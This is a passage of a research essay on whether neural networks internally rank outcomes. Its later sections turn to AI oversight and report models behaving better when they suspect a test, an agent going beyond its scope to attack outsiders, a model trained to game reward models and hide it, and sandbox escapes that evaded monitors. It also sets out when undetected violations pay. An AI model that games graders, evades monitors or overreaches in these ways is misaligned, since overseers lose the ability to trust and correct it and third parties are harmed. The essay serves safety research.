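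This is the closest these experiments come to an ordering that takes the future into account, but it does not require look-ahead. People usually write about hard work with approval, partly because it tends to be rewarded. A model trained on their writing could recall that hard work is valued and rate it highly without representing the promotion. A revaluation test could distinguish recall from look-ahead. If the prompt added that this employer dismisses its hardest workers, a model that looks ahead should rate hard work lower.

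Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the utility of an outcome from a model's activations as it read the text. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The activations therefore contain much of the ranking, but much of it can also be inferred from the text itself, since a probe that detected money, death and illness would put many of the 500 outcomes in roughly the right order.

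### Ties, order and wording

The best-known result of *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o ranked nationalities this way because it was forced to choose. When they asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

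Neither scale shows what the network represents. GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives are equal while still ranking them internally. Or the forced choice may only reflect how the model breaks ties, similar to the competition between equally good routes in the Sokoban network.

A mere tie-break should disappear when one option saves many more lives, and an exchange rate of ten to one implies that it does not. However, the calculation can make a slight preference look large. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

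U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. With Δb = 0.23, the rate is 1.3 if a is 1 but 10 if a is 0.1. A model whose preferences depend little on the number of lives will therefore seem to value nationalities very differently, even if it only slightly favours one.

The order of the options also affects the answers. When two outcomes have similar utilities, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" whichever outcome comes first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. They averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50 per cent preference, and the utilities then predicted choices left out of the fitting much better. This improvement shows that a consistent ranking remains once the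 bias is removed. It doesn't show that the models are expressing indifference, because averaging would also cancel an ordinary bias towards one letter.

The evidence on whether wording affects models' expressed preferences seems to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, varied the phrasing, punctuation and option labels, and placed questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues gave models survey questions about social attitudes. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

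Both results can be right, because when outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid impact, the correlation can stay high even if many closely ranked outcomes switch order. The ranking is probably robust for large differences and unreliable for small ones, which include most of the politically sensitive comparisons.

### Do the preferences carry over?

A utility function that fits one set of choices may not predict others. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by writing seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. The versions ranged from weakest to strongest in whatever property made the outcome worth choosing, and another model checked that the order was clear. They then had language models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a stronger version less often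 than a weaker one against the same alternative.

GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3 per cent of comparisons without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini met it in 54.1 and 74.3 per cent, so coherence did not simply increase with model size. The standard is strict because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, though a model that always rejects all seven still passes. The test resembles revaluation. Choices often follow the change in the outcome, but less reliably than a single utility function would imply.

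Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first replicated the fitting procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome either high or low. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prompts.

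| Change to the prompt | Entries with the change judged better (%) |
|---|---|
| Winning funds a high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2 |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2 |
| Winning funds a harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5 |

The models could therefore write better when the prompt asked them to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. For that prospect to improve its writing, a model would have to represent that better writing makes winning more likely and that winning brings about the outcome, and then favour better writing for that reason. A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked without doing any of this. It might also treat the sponsor as fictional.

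The result for harmful causes shows that the stated consequence can affect the models' work. This may be because the models represented the outcome of winning as bad. But training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and a partial refusal triggered by the mention of harm would produce the same effect.

Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

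### A preference vector for tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied choices with a more immediate result, in which the model picks one of two tasks and then does it. They used 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition maths and harmful requests, and fitted utilities to the choices of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They then showed each model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the activations at the end of the request. They call the probe's direction the preference vector.

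On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe might achieve this by detecting what a task is about, so they trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text. This probe predicted both models' utilities less accurately, especially on new topics. The preference vector also does more than detect harmful requests. When the researchers refitted everything without the main set of harmful requests, the vector's direction in Gemma barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

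Because the probe reads the activations for one task at a time, its output cannot result from comparing that task with an alternative. This avoids one of Hayden and Niv's objections to value neurons, which is that their activity may reflect a decision already made.

Gilg and colleagues set three conditions for calling a representation evaluative. It must predict the model's preferences across tasks and contexts, it must change when the model's evaluation of the same task changes, and altering it must alter the model's choice.

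To test the second condition, they added sentences such as "You adore cheese" to the prompt. For tasks about the subject of the added sentence, changes in the probe's output correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. In a subtler test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character liked or disliked something. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the probe's output changed more for the task related to that sentence than for any of the other 49 tasks.

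They also used a prompt that describes an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They wrote responses that carried out 500 harmful requests and 500 similar benign ones, and applied the probe at the end of each response. With no persona prompt, the probe scored harmful responses in Gemma 4.52 lower than benign ones on average. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 higher. The text-encoder probe, given the same persona prompt, still scored harmful responses 1.01 lower.

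This reversal is less general than the other results. It occurred only in Gemma and only after the response. The gap between harmful and benign shrank without reversing at the end of the request in Gemma and at both points in Qwen.

To test the third condition, the researchers showed Gemma two tasks, added the preference vector to the activations for one and subtracted it from those for the other. At the largest strength they report, Gemma chose the task with the added vector with a probability of about 0.99. When they reversed the signs, the probability of choosing that task was about 0.01. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Like swapping the rooms in the two-room problem, testing every pair in both orders shows that the change cannot simply have pushed the model towards "A" or "B".

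Gemma also seems to rate each task a few layers before it settles on one. Steering worked best in layers 17 to 26. To find where Gemma stores its decision, Gilg and colleagues replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that listed the same tasks in the opposite order. This often reversed the choice, but only from about layer 25 to layer 34.

But the third condition fails on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering moved the probability of a choice by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma at a similar strength. Much stronger steering did not reliably help. The probe predicts utilities better on Qwen than on Gemma, so this is another case where accurate decoding does not imply control.

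Even Gemma made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs when the researchers removed the vector's direction from its activations. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96 per cent the same. The researchers suggest that many other directions also contribute to the choice. They also allow that removing any single direction may be too small a change to matter, though the effect of removing random directions counts against this. Steering may instead work through a mechanism that Gemma rarely uses, as in the debate that Méloux and colleagues describe. Steering with the vector is enough to control Gemma's choices, but there is no evidence that Gemma normally depends on it.

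### Preference or compliance

Under a persona prompt, the vector might track how well a task fits the prompt instead of how much the model favours the task. An evil persona's instructions call for harm, so a harmful task would score high in either case.

Gilg and colleagues answer that steering can make the evil persona choose a benign task. They argue that if the vector increased compliance with the prompt, it should push the model towards the harmful task whichever task they steer. This rules out a general increase in compliance, but the vector could still label a task as what the prompt asks for. Adding that label to a benign task would make a model that follows the prompt choose it.

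Their tests with conflicting instructions are better evidence. In one, the researchers tell the model that it loves cheese and finds maths tedious, and the task is a maths problem about cheese. The prompt does not specify how to weigh the two, yet changes in the probe's output had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices. The researchers also trained the probe without any persona prompt. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained in the same way helped predict the preferences of eleven characters that other researchers had created by fine-tuning, again with no persona prompt.

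The vector may instead represent a different kind of compliance, willingness to carry out a request, and this is harder to rule out. Adding the vector throughout the text raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent, and subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless ones. But at high strength the model also rejected tasks as beneath it, which willingness alone does not explain. A task might also score high because the model predicts that it will succeed.

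All these readings concern a task the model could start now. The vector ranks available actions, and it could do so without representing their consequences. To count as an outcome ordering, the ranking should change when a task's result changes but the task stays the same. For example, researchers could tell the model that someone will delete one of the two finished essays unread, then check whether the probe's output for that essay falls. Without such a test, the preference vector is best understood as a recalled value for kinds of task, with little or no look-ahead.

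### One network, several orderings

Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of seven personas in Gemma: the default assistant and six created with prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. They trained probes on each persona and tested them on every other, and in all 42 cases the probe did better than simply predicting that the second persona had the first one's preferences.

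The personas seem to share part of a preference scale, though they rank different tasks highest. Steering with the assistant's vector controlled the choices of all six prompted personas. In open conversation, it made the evil persona more evil but left the default assistant with the lowest possible evilness score. The sharing is only partial, since the probe's predictions stayed biased towards the persona the researchers had trained it on.

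Whether personas share a representation of preferences may also depend on how they arise. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, the probe for the original assistant barely predicted the new preferences (a correlation of −0.10), and the probe for the sadistic persona barely predicted the original ones (0.05). The fine-tuned Llama characters gave a different result, but the cause is unclear because the models, characters and training methods all differed.

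A chess network has one standard of success, but a language model can rank the same options in opposite ways depending on a paragraph in its prompt. A measured ordering therefore describes a network's preferences in a particular context. A probe may still detect which option the model favours across contexts, even when the favoured option changes.

### Valence and later choices

Some researchers start from valence, the positive or negative quality of emotional states, instead of from choices. At Anthropic, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified internal directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports that these directions predict and causally influence the model's preferences. It also cites work by Han and colleagues, who compared a model's activations after reward and after punishment in a neutral task.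 The resulting directions tracked progress towards the goal and affected whether the model backtracked.

Berg and Kaiser tested whether a hidden positive or negative state affects a later choice. They computed a valence direction from passages that describe states such as contentment and dread. A model then wrote short passages about being in two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They ran this text through the model again, adding the valence direction only during the passages about one zone. They then stopped adding the direction and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

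The visible text was the same in every condition, and only the stored activations from earlier tokens, which the model reads through attention, differed. In five of the seven open models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. The effect reversed when the question was which zone to avoid, so steering had not simply made the zone's name more likely to appear in the answer.

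This is a kind of revaluation test, because the researchers changed the value attached to an option without changing its description. The model can pass it by retrieving the value that the stored activations associate with each zone, without representing what would happen there.

The value also seems to be attached to the zone rather than to the model's own experience. When the passages described a visit by someone called Maya, steering them affected the model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. It also changed the model's predictions about what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose.

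The effect was not robust in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma result is surprising because Gilg and colleagues could control that model's task choices almost completely. Part of the explanation may be that Berg and Kaiser steered Gemma at layer 31, beyond the range in which the preference vector worked best.

Language models apparently learn to represent valence before they learn to use it in making choices. Berg and Kaiser compared versions of the open model OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of training. The valence direction was nearly the same in all of them, but it hardly affected choices in the base model, which was trained only to predict text. Most of the effect appeared during preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour responses that people or other models rated higher.

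Finally, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo a tool that removed the steering. The model used it in about 35 per cent of rounds under strong negative steering, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and about 7 per cent under random directions. This might mean that the model acts to leave a state it represents as bad. But the steering was still active when the model chose whether to use the tool, so it could have triggered the action directly. Negative activations could make "reset" a more likely next step without the model comparing its present state with the one that would follow.

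## What the answer changes for oversight

People who oversee an AI system want to know what it will do in situations they have not seen. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. How much inspecting the network's internals can help depends on how the network chooses. One internal evaluator might govern its choices, its behaviour might come from many amortised heuristics, or an evaluator and heuristics might compete.

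### One evaluator: retargeting the search

If one evaluator governs a network's choices, overseers could read its ranking of outcomes, compare it with the ranking they intended and perhaps edit it. Wentworth (2022) proposes a version of this called "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would find the network's internal concept for the intended goal and the search process that selects its plans, then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

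The proposal assumes that the network has learned concepts similar to the ones people use, so that one of them can serve as the target. It also assumes that the search is retargetable, meaning that it takes a goal as an input and still works when the goal changes. If both assumptions hold, the edit solves the inner alignment problem, which is that a network may pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. Designers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Researchers would probably also have to repeat the edit during training, before a half-formed search developed toward a different goal.

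*The pointer resolution problem* objects that even if a network has a concept of what we care about, that concept could be fuzzy. For example, a concept of "what the user wants" might be precise enough to predict a user's next message but too vague to evaluate a plan that no user has ever considered, and a powerful search would consider many such plans.

Most of the discussion under Wentworth's essay is about whether a capable search can be separated from its goal. A standard method called A* shows the difficulty. It extends whichever partial path has the lowest

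f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching point n and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. Suppose two points each cost 3 steps to reach, and the old goal is 2 steps from the first and 8 from the second. Their scores are 5 and 11, so the search extends the first. If a researcher moves the goal next to the second point but leaves h as it was, the search still extends the first. One commenter argues that the estimates in a powerful system would be very specific to its goal, so changing the goal alone would not be enough.

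Wentworth answers that a system can generate estimates for any goal by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works for every target. Another commenter replies that Stockfish gets its speed from rules for judging who will win, and that those rules would be useless if it were retargeted to have as many pawns as possible. A retargeted system might then work but perform much worse than its specialised competitors.

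The networks that researchers have examined mostly support the sceptics. The cheese agent comes closest to having a replaceable goal, since editing one activation could send it somewhere else, but the edit could only specify a location. In the Sokoban network, the aim of getting boxes onto targets is built into the weights that start and extend paths, and nobody has found a single place to substitute another aim. Jenner thinks it unlikely that Leela has the "goal slot" that retargeting requires. Any search it performs is probably specific to chess, and it could search without representing the objective of winning.

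Language models accept new goals through their prompts, which is a kind of retargeting, but a prompt does not remove the tendencies learned in training. The gridworld agent that kept fetching a useless key represented its goal well enough to reach it.

### Many rules: testing across situations

If a network's behaviour comes from many heuristics, there is no single objective to inspect. Researchers could still identify individual heuristics, but they would also have to know which ones apply in a new situation and what happens when they conflict. Overseers would therefore have to rely mainly on testing the network in many situations.

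Passing many tests is weak evidence against rare failures. If a network fails in a share p of situations, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. KataGo, for example, could have played thousands of games against ordinary opponents without anyone discovering its weakness with ring-shaped groups.

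Failures can also be hard to find after they have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had gained access to real systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further incidents of similar severity. The result is reassuring about those records, but all four incidents came from tests where the same partner had accidentally left the internet connected, and a different setup mistake might have revealed a different failure.

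Tests are less informative still if the model behaves differently when it suspects one. Let q be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, and let m₁ and m₀ be its rates of misbehaviour with and without that suspicion. Its overall rate is

q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀

Suppose the rate is 1 per cent when the model suspects a test (m₁) and 20 per cent when it doesn't (m₀). If the model suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs but only 10 per cent of real uses, the overall rate is 1.8 per cent in testing and 18.1 per cent in real use. More tests of the same kind would only make the 1.8 per cent estimate more precise.

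According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure does not show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or how much its behaviour changed.

A small experiment provides some evidence of a change. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent without the line. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative and comes from one task. The line might also have worked as a reminder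 to behave well, which would reduce cheating even in a model with no concept of a test.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between generations of models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which could be due to improved training or awareness of the evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists underestimated evaluation awareness and misalignment that appears only in particular contexts among the limitations of its safety argument. Internal evidence could help with both problems. If researchers could read a model's ranking of its options, they could check whether the ranking changes when the model identifies its situation as a likely test.

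### When an evaluator and habits compete

The evidence from chess and language models often suggests a mixture, in which an evaluation influences the choice but other tendencies can outweigh it. A simple model of this gives each action a the score

S(a) = βQ̂(a) + h(a)

where Q̂ is the network's internal evaluation, h is the push from heuristics, and β is the weight of the evaluation. Suppose Q̂ rates a safe action 2 points above a harmful one, while the heuristics favour the harmful action by 3 points. With β = 1 the network chooses the harmful action, and with β = 2 it chooses the safe one. An overseer who could read only Q̂ would see the same ranking both times and predict the safe action.

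Leela's forgotten puzzles and the proposed cases of value-policy dissociation in language-model agents may be failures of this kind. To predict the action, overseers would also need to know β and h, both of which could vary between situations. Retargeting would also be incomplete, because it would correct the evaluator but leave the heuristics unchanged.

A security incident at AISI in July 2026 provides a behavioural parallel. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it tried to attack outsiders by getting malicious code into software.

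Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested the model in simulated versions of the incident. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An overseer who relied on the model's answers would have mispredicted its actions. Tests on models from other companies gave similar results.

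This could be a conflict between an evaluation and a habit of completing the task. But Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, so the direct question may have led it to assess the situation correctly for the first time. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by reading the model's activations during the attack. If it still represented the targets as real people and the attack as harmful, something else must have outweighed that information. If it represented the targets as simulated, its actions were consistent with a mistaken belief.

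### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest practical test of whether overseers can discover an unknown objective. The researchers deliberately trained a language model to have the objective of pleasing reward models, which score answers during training in place of human raters.

The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about. This resembles passing a revaluation test, because the model's beliefs about what reward models liked changed its behaviour without any reward for the new behaviour. A general aim would explain this more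 easily than a collection of separate habits.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and failed to find the objective.

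The result is encouraging for audits with full access, but the conditions were favourable. The training data contained documents that described the biases, so a team that found them had most of the answer. An objective that developed during ordinary training would leave no such description. The teams also identified the objective without locating an evaluator. Features related to reward models show that the model has knowledge about reward models, but they do not show which quantity, if any, ranks its possible answers. Developers can learn from such an audit that a model has the wrong aim, but not which part of the model to edit.

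Some laboratories now use internal evidence in routine audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 received such a score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

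cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A model that suspects a test could become more careful, or it could take more risks because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. The judge's score also depends on an interpretation of the readouts. Suppressing the representation of being tested and running the same task again would show more directly whether the choice depended on it, provided that random changes of the same size had no such effect.

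### Would a model represent its expected grade?

Marks and colleagues trained an objective into their model that resembles one ordinary training might produce. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human ratings, raised this concern at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to the summary in *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026), he argued that training gives models an incentive to score highly instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

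Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive for agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when a monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule raises the chance of success by Δs, success earns R, and the monitor imposes a penalty L with probability d, the violation pays when

Δs·R > d·L

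For example, if a violation raises the chance of success from 40 to 90 per cent, and R is 10 and L is 20, the agent gains on average from violating if the monitor catches fewer than a quarter of violations. Further training can lower d by making the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum also argues that an agent may learn to respect safety rules only in the contexts where its training rewarded doing so.

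This describes what training favours, and a network could respond to that training without representing a grade. Turner's argument about reward implies that training might only strengthen a habit, such as writing programs that return the exact answers the tests check for. Or the network might predict how each possible answer will score and choose the one with the highest predicted score. Both networks would cheat in training, but they call for different responses. Developers might remove the habit by fixing the tasks that taught it. A network that compares expected grades would look for mistakes in the fixed tasks' graders too, and it would behave well wherever it expected those graders to catch cheating.

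To find out whether a model represents the expected grade, researchers would need cases where the grade and the quality of the work differ. The table shows the readings to expect for three programs.

| Program | If the readout tracks the grade | If the readout tracks quality |
|---|---|---|
| Works, and the grader accepts it | High | High |
| Fails for users, but returns the answers the grader checks | High | Low |
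| Works, but a faulty grader rejects it | Low | High |

The probes for success on maths problems cannot distinguish correctness from reward, because in those experiments the correct answer also earned the reward.

The reading should also change when the grading changes. If the prompt states that the grader now penalises long answers, the reading for a long answer should fall before the model writes it, even if the user needs the detail. The reading should work for essays as well as programs.

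Even a reading that passed these tests might only be a prediction of the grade. To show that the model seeks high grades, researchers would have to raise the represented grade of one answer and find that the model chooses it more often, then do the same for the other answer. They would also have to check whether the representation affects choices when the model believes nobody will grade its work. The model that Marks and colleagues trained would be a good place to start, because a method that finds no expected grade there would probably not find a subtler one elsewhere.

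These checks could help predict how long present methods will work. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If models are learning to pursue the grade itself, better graders would leave that aim in place and only make it harder to satisfy by cheating.

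### What a value readout can support

In 2023, Garriga-Alonso, who later worked on the Sokoban network, hoped that networks would contain candidate plans with evaluations attached, and that probes could find them. Garriga-Alonso planned to test the probes on small models with known rewards, then apply them to realistic models in the hope of learning whether a particular model has long-term goals. Correcting any such goals would be a further step.

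Jenner judged the evidence of look-ahead in Leela "only mildly useful for AI safety". One reason was that a vague high-level understanding of how a network works has no obvious application. Developers looking for a part of the network that matters for safety may find it easier to probe for it directly. The other reason was that the usual safety arguments about learned search concern a compact, explicit objective, which Jenner did not expect to find in Leela.

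The Sokoban results support parts of both views. Researchers found plans in the network and could change them, but it is still disputed whether anything in the network ranks those plans by outcome. A plan can be useful to overseers even if they don't know the goal behind it. For example, if an agent's activations show that it is about to delete the records of its actions, that is reason enough to stop it.

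The evidence needed from a value readout depends on the claim that overseers want to make.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about which option is better | The readout ranks options from the same starting point better than baselines such as the raw input |
| The network will choose the option with the highest reading | The readout has predicted choices in similar situations, including ones where the network makes mistakes |
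| The network chooses an option because it represents the outcome as better | Changing the reading changes the choice in both directions, and removing it impairs the choice more than control changes do |
| The network will rank options the same way in use | The ranking stays the same under other personas and when the model does not suspect a test |
| The network has no harmful objective | No readout is sufficient, because the ranking may take a form that the probe cannot detect |

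Overseers have good reasons to want such readouts anyway. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's tests indicate that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Monitors usually read an agent's actions and written reasoning, but models can now do more without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous limit was about 6. Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox in 64 per cent of runs, but 45 per cent of the attempts it made succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. A readout from the activations could reveal a plan that appears in neither an agent's actions nor its written reasoning.

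A probe that is accurate on average can still raise mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe correctly classifies 98 per cent of the harmful actions and 98 per cent of the harmless ones. It catches 98 harmful actions but also raises 19,998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 is real. Overseers could use the probe to choose which actions to inspect, but not to block every action it flags.

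Developers might also train a model until the readout looks right. This would reward any change that produces a good reading, including one that moves the relevant information to where the probe cannot detect it. The reading could therefore improve even if the model's choices stayed the same. Developers who train against one readout should judge the result by other evidence, such as a probe they kept out of training and the model's behaviour in situations that show no signs of being a test.
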